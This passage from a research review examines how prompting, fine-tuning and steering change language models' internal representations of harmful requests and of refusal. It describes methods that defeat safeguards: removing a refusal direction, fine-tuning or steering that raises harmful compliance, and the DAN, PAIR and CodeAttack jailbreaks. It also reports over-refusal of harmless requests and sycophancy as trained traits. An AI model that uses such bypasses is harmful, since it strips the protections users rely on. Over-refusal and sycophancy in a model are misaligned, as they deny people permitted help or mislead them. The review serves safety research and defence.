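(2, −1, 0.25), (2, 1, 0.25), (−2, −1, −0.25), (−2, 1, −0.25)

and the rows of Y, the edited states, are the same with zero in first place. This gives

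‖YᵀX‖² = 20.0625, ‖XᵀX‖ ≈ 16.74, ‖YᵀY‖ ≈ 4.01

CKA ≈ 20.0625 / (16.74 × 4.01) ≈ 0.30

CKA falls this far because the edit deleted the first coordinate, which accounted for most of the variation. A refitted probe still classifies every state correctly, because the third coordinate is 0.5 for harmful states and 0 for harmless ones. Multiplying the third coordinate by eight recovers the deleted one.

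The result is very different if we instead remove the direction of the difference between the harmful and harmless means, (4, 0, 0.5), which is only about 7 degrees from the first axis. The harmful states then become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 0), identical to the harmless ones, so no probe of any kind can separate them.

| Intervention | Frozen probe calls harmful | Best refitted probe | CKA with original | Distance harmful states move |
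|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 4 | perfect | 1 | 0 |
| Add (−3, 0, 0) | 0 of 4 | perfect | 1 | 3 |
| Remove the first coordinate | 0 of 4 | perfect | 0.30 | 4 |
| Remove the difference of means | 0 of 4 | chance | 0.24 | 4.03 |

In a real model, harmful and harmless requests may differ in how widely their hidden states spread as well as in their means, and removing the difference of means would leave the difference in spread. A model can also carry information that its output layer does not respond to. The table still shows that we can't infer how much information is left from the output or from the size of the change, though both inferences are common. All three interventions produce the same output from the frozen probe, and the two removals move the harmful states almost equally far, yet one removal leaves the distinction fully recoverable and the other destroys it.

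## Similarity studies of how far activations move

Similarity studies compare whole sets of hidden states from before and after an intervention, so they can be used even though nobody knows in advance which of a real model's thousands of coordinates separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Their most consistent result is that SFT changes later layers more than earlier ones. They also show that two interventions can produce equally accurate answers while arranging the hidden states very differently.

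### Worked examples in the prompt against fine-tuning

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared SFT with few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt. They tested models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They prompted the models with up to five examples, and separately fine-tuned them with LoRA until accuracy was comparable to five-example prompting. They recorded the hidden state of the prompt's last token, from which the model produces its answer letter.

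Their method treats the hidden states at each layer as a landscape with hills where the states crowd together. It begins by estimating the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the states vary locally, which is far smaller than the number of coordinates. It then estimates the density around each state from the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour:

ρ = k / (N·V)

k is 16, N is the number of states, and V is the volume of a ball that reaches the 16th neighbour. Finally, the method finds the peaks in density and the highest pass between each pair. If a peak does not rise significantly above the pass, the method merges the two peaks. Each remaining peak defines a cluster, so researchers don't have to choose the number of clusters beforehand. Doimo and colleagues compared the clusters with known labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match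 and 0 for no correspondence.

The geometry of the representations changed abruptly halfway through the network. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intrinsic dimension rose from 2.5 to a peak around layer 16, then fell sharply over the next three layers. The peak was 14 for the plain prompt, 16.5 with five examples and 21 after fine-tuning. With examples in the prompt, the number of clusters dropped from 60–70 before the transition to 10–20 after it.

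Examples in the prompt mainly affected the layers before this transition, where they grouped questions by subject. With five examples, the index of how well clusters matched subjects reached 0.82 in Llama 3 8B, compared with less than 0.27 for the plain prompt. In the layer with the best match, 75 of 77 clusters had more than 80% of their questions from a single subject, and related subjects such as chemistry and physics were near each other. The fine-tuned model looked much like the original in the layers before the transition. After the transition, clusters matched answer letters better in the fine-tuned model, where the index reached about 0.25, than with examples in the prompt, where it stayed below 0.05.

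This contrast may not hold for stronger models. In Llama 3 70B, the late layers scored between 0.35 and 0.40 with examples in the prompt, close to the fine-tuned model's 0.45. Late layers can also encode the answer when the index is low. Llama 3 8B was about as accurate with five examples as after fine-tuning, so its late layers must have encoded the answers even though they formed no separate hills. Doimo and colleagues point out that a straight boundary can separate classes that share one hill.

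They also compared the fine-tuned models with the originals directly, by measuring the share of each question's nearest neighbours that stayed the same. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, this share fell from 0.5 to about 0.3 between layers 13 and 17. Fine-tuning changed the later layers more, but it had already replaced half of the neighbours by the middle of the network.

### Similar accuracy from different prompts

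Prompts also differ from one another. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) had base models (models with no instruction training) sort sentences into five emotions. Some prompts listed the categories in an instruction, and others gave worked examples. A third kind, the soft prompt, uses vectors instead of words. These vectors are placed before the input, and an optimiser adjusts them.

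They treated the hidden states of all the sentences in one category as a cloud of points. Their main measure, manifold capacity, describes how easily a linear classifier could separate the clouds, and is roughly the number of separable categories per dimension. To explain changes in capacity, they measured each cloud's radius (the largest distance between two of its points) and its dimension, using the participation ratio:

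D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The λs are the variances along the cloud's principal axes. D is 10 for a cloud that spreads equally along ten axes and 1 for a cloud that varies along a single axis. The researchers also measured correlations between the axes of different clouds, and between each cloud's axes and its centre.

In early and middle layers, worked examples made the emotions easier to separate at the sentence's tokens, while instructions had little effect. At the last token, instructions increased capacity from about layer 8 onwards, and examples increased it further. But with five or fewer examples, the models were less accurate than with an instruction.

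Kirsanov and colleagues attribute this gap to readout alignment, or how well the model's output matrix matches the directions that separate the clouds. Accuracy with five examples ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6, depending on which examples they chose, while capacity at the final layer barely changed. They also shuffled the labels consistently, for instance by labeling joyful sentences "Anger". The models predicted both the shuffled and the original labels poorly, but capacity was about as high as with the correct labels. A model can thus preserve a distinction internally and still give the wrong answer, just as it can recognize harm and still not refuse.

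Soft prompts mainly changed later layers and left the early layers' representation of the sentence unchanged. This pattern is closer to what Doimo and colleagues found for SFT than to what they found for worked examples, although the two studies used different measures.

Kirsanov and colleagues also labelled each sentence by topic and intent to check how a prompt for one task affected categories it did not mention. Adding examples of an unrelated task made the other categories easier to separate at the last token in earlier layers, but harder in the final ones. Soft prompts made unrelated categories far harder to separate than the added examples did. A probe on the last layer could therefore miss a distinction that is still clear in the middle of the network.

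### Decomposing a prompt's effect

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, asked what kind of movement a change of prompt produces. They presented the same texts or images after two prompts, A and B, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" The experiments covered three language models, three vision-language models and six datasets. At each layer, they looked for a single map that would turn every item's hidden state under prompt A into its state under prompt B. They tried five classes of map, each including the one before it as a special case:

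| Class | Map applied to hidden state x | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | The same shift for every item |
| Rigid with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | Rotation or reflection, and one change of size |
| Rigid with axis scaling | b + (x − a)QD | A separate stretch along each rotated axis |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | Any linear mixing of coordinates |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Curved changes, computed by a small neural network |

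Here x is a row vector, Q is a rotation or reflection matrix, c is a positive number, D is a diagonal matrix and M is any matrix. For every class except translation, a and b are the mean states under A and B. For translation, b is the difference between those means, like an ordinary steering vector.

They fitted each map by minimising the squared error on four fifths of the items and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five portions. The best rotation has an exact solution, known as orthogonal Procrustes. Subtract the mean from each table of hidden states, X_A and X_B, and factor the product of the centred tables by singular value decomposition:

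X_AᵀX_B = UΣVᵀ, Q = UVᵀ

Axis scaling keeps this Q and fits a separate stretch along each axis. The affine map comes from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large entries in M. The nonlinear map is a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, so its result is only a lower limit on what nonlinear maps could explain.

Let E₀ be the total squared distance between the A and B states, and Eₖ the distance that remains after applying the best map of class k. The share of the prompt's effect that the class explains is

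R²ₖ = (E₀ − Eₖ) / E₀

and its own contribution is the increase over the previous class. If, say, the distance is 100 at first, 40 after translation and 30 after adding rotation and uniform scaling, translation contributes 0.6 and the rigid class 0.1.

Translation explained the largest share of the movement, especially in early layers. The affine class added the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis scaling and nonlinear maps added the least, in roughly equal amounts. This order held for all six kinds of prompt pair, including pairs in which prompt A was an irrelevant question. In early layers, translation explained less of the movement in OPT-2.7B, the oldest of the language models, than in Llama 3 8B or Qwen3 8B. The total movement grew with depth, from 0.0001–0.01 of the states' squared size in early layers to 0.1–1 at the top.

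To see which parts of the change matter for behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran the model under prompt A, replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. Translation alone often made the answers suit prompt B, and each richer class of map improved them further. But translation, rotation and uniform scaling preserve the relative distances between items, so they cannot produce the grouping by emotion that prompt B creates. Axis scaling recovered part of that grouping, and the affine map recovered nearly all of it, with a matching improvement in behaviour. The nonlinear map did only slightly better than the affine map.

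In one case, translation alone got a model to count people in photographs, but the count itself also depended on rotation and scaling. Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a vision-language model, photographs along with the question "What is the capital of France?", and it answered "Paris". They then translated its hidden state towards "How many people are in this image?" The model answered "two", even for photographs where inserting the actual hidden state from the second question gave "four" or "five". When they added rotation and uniform scaling, the model answered "four" and "five" for those photographs.

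CKA ignores translation, so the largest component of a prompt's effect, which is a translation, cannot lower the score even if it changes the model's answer. Translation, rotation and uniform scaling also lose no information, since reversing them restores every hidden state. Other affine maps can lose information, because their matrix M can flatten a direction and erase whatever varied along it.

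Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested only instructions, and their maps did not always transfer. Translation explained much less in the deeper layers of Llama 3 8B when they applied maps fitted on emotional stories to passages in different writing styles.

### How closely steering imitates a prompt

If translation explains most of a prompt's effect, a steering vector should come close to reproducing it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, tested this with personality traits, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and "evil". They took responses that a model had written under an instruction to show the trait, and fed them back through the model without the instruction. They could then compare the shift that steering caused at each token, Δ_steer, with the shift that the instruction had caused, Δ_prompt:

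relative error = ‖Δ_prompt − Δ_steer‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

An error of 0 means steering reproduces the prompted state exactly, and an error of 1 means steering gets no closer to that state than not steering at all.

For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, steering at a single layer pushed the error above 1 at that layer, meaning that the steered states were further from the prompted ones than unsteered states were. In later layers the error fell below 1. The instruction strongly affected some tokens and hardly affected others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers partly undo this mismatch. They saw similar trends for other models and traits.

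Steering matched prompting much more closely when it used vectors trained for every layer to imitate the prompted states, with a strength that could vary from token to token. From layer 10 onwards, the steered states were closer to the prompted states than were the states produced by a differently worded instruction for the same trait. At the same level of coherence on Llama-3.2-3B, the trained method scored 92.5 for showing the requested traits, compared with 91.5 for prompting and 28.9 for a difference-of-means vector at one layer. The distance between steering and prompting therefore depends on the design of the vector and the layer measured, so no single distance is typical of steering.

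Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that under some practical assumptions, almost surely no text prompt can exactly reproduce a steered hidden state. They warn against treating a successful steering attack as evidence that a prompt could achieve the same thing. The theorem rules out only exact reproduction, so a prompt that produces a nearby state might still produce the same behaviour.

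### SFT against DPO and reinforcement learning

Like Doimo and colleagues, studies that apply CKA to SFT find the largest changes in later layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports CKA scores above 0.98 between the original and fine-tuned versions of OLMo2-32B up to layer 56, after which the two versions diverge. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern across four models and every task it tested. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that sharp changes in CKA identify, before fine-tuning, the layers that SFT is most likely to modify.

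The most controlled comparison of SFT with preference training comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* Starting from the same Llama-3.1-8B base model, they used SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO to make the model more or less sycophantic, and more or less prone to repeating itself. A sparse classifier selected the MLP units that best predicted each behaviour, and principal component analysis found the main directions of variation among those units. Wang and colleagues then measured how far training had turned the space spanned by these directions. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the old and new spaces, and r is the number of directions, then

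overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / r

The overlap is the average squared cosine of the angles between the spaces, so it equals 1 when the spaces coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The overlaps and angles below are averages over both behaviours and both directions of training. The last two columns give one of the paper's two behavioural scores for sycophancy.

| Training | Overlap with base | Mean angle | Score when trained towards sycophancy | Score when trained away from it |
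|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.745 | 25.1° | 0.886 | 0.442 |
| DPO | 0.939 | 7.6° | 0.370 | 0.342 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.632 | 32.8° | 0.851 | 0.389 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry behind a behaviour, while DPO mostly changes how the model uses the geometry it already has. But DPO may have moved the representation less because it changed the behaviour less. Training in opposite directions separated the SFT models by 0.444 on one behavioural score but the DPO models by only 0.028, and the DPO gap was similarly small on the other score. Models trained with DPO after SFT ended up further from the base model's geometry than models trained with SFT alone.

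Evidence from reinforcement learning avoids some of this difficulty. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared models that had reached similar performance on a new task. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, their similarity to the base model, measured with a variant of CKA that compares local neighbourhoods, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) decomposed activations into features and found that SFT created many features the original model lacked and suppressed many it had, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the original set. *PRISM* (2026) compared three models before and after reinforcement learning and found CKA above 0.998 at every layer.

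Representations can change even when the CKA score is that high. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) followed a Llama-based model, Tülu 3.1 8B, through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The last stage steadily lowered the effective rank, a measure of how many directions the hidden states use, but SFT and DPO did not. CKA gives little weight to directions with low variance, so it could easily fail to detect this drop. These reinforcement learning results are also weak evidence about RLHF, whose reward comes from a model of human preferences instead of success at a task.

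### From ordinary tasks to harmful requests

No study appears to have compared activations under prompting, SFT, preference training and steering on one model. Researchers have compared prompting with SFT, prompting with steering, and SFT with DPO or reinforcement learning. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers prompting, steering and fine-tuning across 50 behaviours, but it scores outputs rather than activations, and it uses GPT-4 for prompting and Llama 3.1 8B for steering and fine-tuning. The separate comparisons can't be combined into a ranking because they use different scales, so an overlap of 0.939 can't be compared with a neighbourhood similarity of 0.94.

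Most of this work also uses exam questions, emotions, mathematics or ordinary web text. One exception, *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), trained models to refuse harmful requests and measured how far the last token's hidden state moved on 400 benign and jailbreak instructions. LoRA moved the states less than full fine-tuning did on benign instructions, and more on jailbreaks. DPO moved them less than SFT on refusals did, but it also improved safety only modestly, which is the same confound as in the sycophancy experiment.

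*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares a base model with its fine-tuned version on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. It divides the CKA distance (1 − CKA) between the two models on the harmful prompts by the distance on the harmless ones. In a three-billion-parameter model, this ratio was between 1.45 and 2.27 in layers 20 to 26, so the representations of harmful prompts changed more than those of harmless prompts in these layers. The ratio was 0.85 to 0.95 in layers 12 to 16. Some early layers also had high ratios, but their CKA distances were below 0.035, which the paper treats as noise. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so part of the difference may reflect topic or style. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the model got worse at telling the two sets apart.

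Results from ordinary tasks suggest that if the middle layers already separate harmful from harmless requests, SFT that mostly alters later layers may change the response but leave that separation largely intact. An instruction that mainly shifts all hidden states by the same amount should also preserve it. Testing these predictions requires a classifier trained on harmful and harmless requests, because CKA can miss the loss of a single direction.

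## Probing studies of whether models still recognise harm

In most experiments so far, a classifier can still separate harmful from harmless requests after an intervention, even when the model has stopped refusing. A second signal, tied to refusal, changes the most. Several of the exceptions depend on which classifier the researchers used and where in the text they applied it.

### Finding the refusal direction

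Arditi and colleagues looked for a single direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some had gone through preference training and others only through fine-tuning. Chat templates add a few tokens after each instruction to mark the end of the user's turn. At each of these tokens, in every layer, the researchers averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average for 128 harmless ones, which gave one candidate direction per token and layer. They tested each candidate on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best prevented refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while changing the model little in other ways.

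Removing that direction largely stopped the models from refusing a new set of 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate safety classifier to check whether the answers were unsafe.

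These interventions show that the direction controls refusal, but not what it represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and hardly any of the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages mixes harm with refusal. The intervention may have made Gemma represent yoga as dangerous, or it may have made Gemma refuse and then generate a reason to match. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead computes its refusal direction from prompts that a model did and did not refuse, so "refusal direction" can mean different vectors in different papers.

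Refusal also involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that the directions were geometrically distinct. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or of tasks beyond the model's ability. Yet steering along any of the 11 directions produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests more often and refusing harmless ones more often. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found cones of directions that can all mediate refusal.

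A prompt can still prevent harmful answers after a model's main refusal direction is removed. When Arditi and colleagues edited the direction out of Llama-2 7B's weights, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without its default system prompt, but to 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference (74.8% without it and 79.2% with it). Llama's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, although further tests suggested that its content did not fully explain the difference.

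### A separate direction for harmfulness

Zhao and colleagues started from the observation that deleting the template tokens after the instruction made chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms at least partly at those tokens. They therefore compared hidden states at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. At both positions, the model has already read the entire request.

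At each position, the researchers located two clusters, one of harmful instructions the model refused and one of harmless instructions it accepted. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests the model had accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests it had refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last token of the prompt the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or accept them. The researchers also tested neighbouring tokens, but both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the last instruction token.

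Zhao and colleagues note that the clustering has another possible explanation. The final token might also encode harm, and the model might be misjudging the requests it mishandles. To separate the harmfulness and refusal signals, they had to intervene on the model. They defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction is about 0.1, so the two are nearly at right angles. But adding either vector to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so the two can't be distinguished by ordinary steering.

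Their solution was a reply-inversion test. After the request, they asked the model whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" for no. The usual link between harm and refusing words is now reversed, because a harmful request calls for an agreeable word. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
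|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the refusal direction to the bomb request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction made requests look more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly". The change is what one would expect from a vector that promotes refusing words whatever the question. The harmfulness direction, by contrast, changed the model's judgement of whether the request was harmful.

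The cake row shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves harm recognition untouched. Zhao and colleagues interpret the "No" under the refusal direction as a sign that the model's judgment had not changed, but a model pushed towards refusing words would say "No" whatever its judgment. In a comment on their forum post, one of them adds that the results are mixed when the answer is not restricted to the two words. The model sometimes ignores the question and declines, and sometimes answers something like "No".

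When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models stopped refusing, but the training had "minimal impact" on their recognition of harm, as measured by the cluster a hidden state falls into. They propose a safety filter, Latent Guard, that classifies requests by these clusters rather than by the model's response. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, Latent Guard was 75% accurate with Qwen2's hidden states, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

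However, the frozen harm probes in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* lost accuracy after a compromising fine-tune, so a classifier fitted before fine-tuning may not be a dependable filter afterwards. This result and the contrary evidence could both hold if fine-tuning sometimes moves the model's distinction between harmful and harmless inputs without erasing it. To confirm that, a refitted probe would have to succeed on the same models where the frozen one failed. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, a forum post, releases cluster centres and harmfulness directions for 39 checkpoints from the training of Olmo 3 7B, which could be used in such tests.

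### Safety prompts

A safety prompt that reduces harmful answers might help the model recognise harm, or it might make the model more willing to refuse harm that it already recognises. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, tested these two explanations on eight chat models with 7 billion parameters each. The models are old by now, but the study was designed so that a probe couldn't succeed by using format or length, a confound that affects many harm probes. Every harmful query had a harmless partner built on the same verb, such as "How to construct a false narrative to deceive others?" and "How to construct a sturdy bridge over a river?" There were 100 of each, with average lengths of 14.0 and 13.8 tokens, although their topics still differed.

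The researchers used the official safety prompts for Llama 2 and Mistral, plus a shortened version of the Llama 2 prompt. They sampled 20 responses to each query. The table gives the percentage of harmful queries each model complied with and the percentage of harmless queries it refused.

| Model | Harmful, no prompt | Harmful, Llama 2 prompt | Harmful, Mistral prompt | Harmful, short prompt | Harmless refused, no prompt | Harmless refused, Llama 2 prompt |
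|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| CodeLlama-instruct | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Vicuna-v1.5 | 21 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Orca-2 | 54 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral-instruct-v0.1 | 65 | 20 | 31 | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| Mistral-instruct-v0.2 | 27 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 67 | 12 | 21 | 29 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenChat-3.5-1210 | 58 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Zheng and colleagues plotted the top-layer hidden state of the last input token along its first two principal components. Without a safety prompt, a straight line separated most harmful queries from harmless ones, even in models that complied with more than half of the harmful queries. Adding a safety prompt did not noticeably improve the separation. The three safety prompts tested moved both harmful and harmless queries in similar directions, generally towards the region where the models refused more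 often. Llama-2-chat complied with none of the harmful queries even without a safety prompt, so adding one changed its scores only by raising false refusals from 4% to 21%.

This fits Cheng and Kriegeskorte's finding that the largest effect of ordinary instructions was a uniform shift of the hidden states. A refitted probe should therefore still succeed.

The plots show only two components of one layer, so they can't rule out a sharper distinction elsewhere in the network, though the researchers looked at further components and saw no clear improvement. They also used the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that requests cluster by whether the model refuses them. The two findings are compatible, since a harmful request that the model accepts can be closer to the harmless cluster and still be on the harmful side of a boundary.

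A second experiment gives some evidence that the models can use the distinction. Zheng and colleagues turned the safety prompt into trainable vectors and optimised them to push harmful queries towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. The trained prompt is the same for every query, so it can affect the two kinds differently only if the model distinguishes them. Training that started from the Llama 2 prompt cut compliance on AdvBench, another set of harmful queries, from 10.3% to 1.4%. The trained vectors may also have sharpened the distinction, because adding a training term for harm recognition improved the results somewhat.

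### Steering for harmless purposes

Steering can unintentionally weaken safety. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors from harmless data and applied them to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it. The first, built from 100 ordinary instructions paired with refusing and complying openings, made the models more compliant. The second made them answer in JSON, a structured data format. The first vector cut Gemma's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the second raised Llama 2's share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%.

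Steering also made the models answer more harmful requests. On 400 such requests with no jailbreak, compliance steering raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% in Llama 3, and JSON steering raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama 2. Next-token probabilities changed most at the first few tokens of the answer, where a model normally begins a refusal.

Before steering, linear probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with high accuracy across layers. The researchers also plotted hidden states from layer 30 in two dimensions and drew a boundary between the harmful and harmless prompts. Compliance steering moved 60.8% of harmful prompts to the harmless side, and JSON steering moved 58.2%. They conclude that steering makes the model represent harmful requests as harmless.

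The plot does not establish that conclusion. It uses t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours together but can distort larger distances, so prompts that cross the boundary in the plot may not cross it in the full space. The plot also compares steered harmful prompts with unsteered harmless ones. If steering moves harmless prompts in the same direction, the boundary between the two groups moves with them, and a probe refitted on steered prompts would find it.

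The formulas suggest that a refitted probe would usually succeed, at least where the steering begins. Compliance steering adds a fixed vector, which erases nothing at the layer where it is added. JSON steering is different. With a unit vector u and a target value z̄, it computes

h̃ = h + (z̄ − uᵀh)u

Multiplying by uᵀ gives uᵀh̃ = z̄ for every token, so the formula replaces all variation along u with a constant. If a model's only information about harm lay along the JSON direction, this would destroy it. That seems unlikely because JSON has little to do with harm, but later layers could still process the shifted states differently. Finding out whether the model still recognises harm would require a probe refitted on steered harmful and harmless prompts. The rise in harmful answers is real either way, since the layers that trigger refusal act as a kind of frozen classifier, which is not refitted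 to the steered states.

### Fine-tuning for agent tasks

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) used only harmless examples to train models to act as agents that browse websites or write and run code. After web training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completed 61.9% of harmful web tasks, up from 23.8%, and refused 7.9%, down from 31.7%.

Part of the increase in harmful conduct comes from improved skill. After training, Qwen2.5-7B completed 57.1% of harmful web tasks, up from 14.3%, even though its refusal rate rose from 3.2% to 12.7%. GLM-4-9B showed a similar pattern. These two models had hardly refused before training, and mostly became better at using websites. But on the coding tasks, refusals fell in all three models.

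Hahm and colleagues trained probes to distinguish 920 harmful chat instructions from 920 harmless ones, using the fine-tuned agents' hidden states averaged over all the tokens of each input. They then used the probes to score 70 harmful web tasks, with a positive score meaning that the probe classified the task as harmful.

| Agent | Average over the input | Final token | Final token with safety prefix |
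|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.14 | −4.87 | 2.29 |
| GLM-4-9B | 3.93 | −6.88 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.45 | −8.18 | 3.91 |

In a task that the paper plots token by token, fine-tuning lowered the probe's score at the final token, but explicitly harmful words such as "hacking tools" still scored high. Zhao and colleagues found a similar split, with harm represented at the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt. Adding the probe's direction at the final token raised the Llama agent's refusals of harmful tasks from 0% to 95.9%, which supports the comparison, but strong steering also made the agent refuse nearly all harmless tasks.

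The final token may still carry information about harm despite its negative scores. The researchers fitted their probe to averages over whole inputs, and the hidden state of one closing token may differ from such an average for reasons unrelated to harm. A probe refitted at the final token, on harmful and harmless web tasks, might well tell the two apart.

Behaviour gives better evidence that recognition survived. The last column of the table shows results with a short text, or prefix, that the researchers placed at the start of the agent's response. It commits the agent to refusing harmful requests and helping with the rest. The higher scores may partly reflect the prefix's wording, since it mentions harm. But with the prefix, the Llama agent refused 79.4% of harmful web tasks, and across the open models success on harmless tasks fell by at most 5%. Because the prefix was the same for every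 task, the fine-tuned model must have distinguished the harmful tasks from the harmless ones. A similar sentence appended to the user's prompt produced refusals in only 14.3% of cases.

### Recognition before and during an answer

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, tracked the harmfulness and refusal signals into the response. They computed one pair of directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at the positions Zhao and colleagues had used, and a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the response. The second harmfulness direction is the average state during harmful answers minus the average during harmless ones. They obtained the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction. The second refusal direction is the average state during refusals minus the average during harmful answers.

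They used the directions to examine three successful jailbreaks. DAN asks the model to play a character without rules. PAIR uses another language model to keep rewording a request until it works, and CodeAttack hides the request in computer code. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks left different traces:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal at the prompt | Refusal signal at the prompt | During the answer |
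|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | present | suppressed | groups with ordinary harmful answers |
| PAIR | negative | present | groups with ordinary harmful answers |
| CodeAttack | suppressed | suppressed | weaker, but distinct from harmless answers |

Only DAN fits the simple account in which a jailbreak turns off refusal but leaves recognition of harm intact. With PAIR and CodeAttack, the model does not initially represent the request as harmful, and the harmfulness signal appears, fully or partly, while the model is writing its answer. The pattern was less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B, where DAN and PAIR prompts had moderate to high values on both the harmfulness and refusal signals.

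Recognising harm during an answer differs from recognising it in a request, because the model only has to register harmful text it has already written. Chua and colleagues also measured each kind of answer at the token where its signal peaked, which makes finding a signal more likely. Their second refusal direction is harder to interpret, because its value was high during answers to the DAN and PAIR jailbreaks, when the model was complying. They suggest that the signal comes too late to stop the model from complying, but a vector whose value can be high throughout a harmful answer may represent something other than refusal.

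The paper's training method tries to make recognition lead to refusal. It fine-tunes a LoRA update so that harmful prompts have a large enough cosine with both directions. If p_harm and p_ref are the two cosines and m is a chosen margin, the penalty for a harmful prompt is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

For harmless prompts, the penalty applies to positive cosines instead. The same terms apply during the answer, and further terms train the model to refuse and keep its other outputs close to the original. The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. CodeAttack's success rate fell least, from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen.

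Chua and colleagues attribute CodeAttack's resistance to the lack of a harm signal for training to build on. This is plausible, but ordinary SFT on the same data also failed against CodeAttack while working well against PAIR, so CodeAttack may simply be unlike the training examples. Stronger evidence comes from a test for false refusals on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where SFT raised Llama's refusal rate from 10.9% to 23.9% and the new method lowered it to 3.5%. Training that uses the model's own distinction between harmful and harmless requests can evidently make refusals more accurate as well as more frequent.

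The two pairs of directions appeared in five model families, with some variation. At layer 27, during the answer, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, so the two are much less separate in Qwen.

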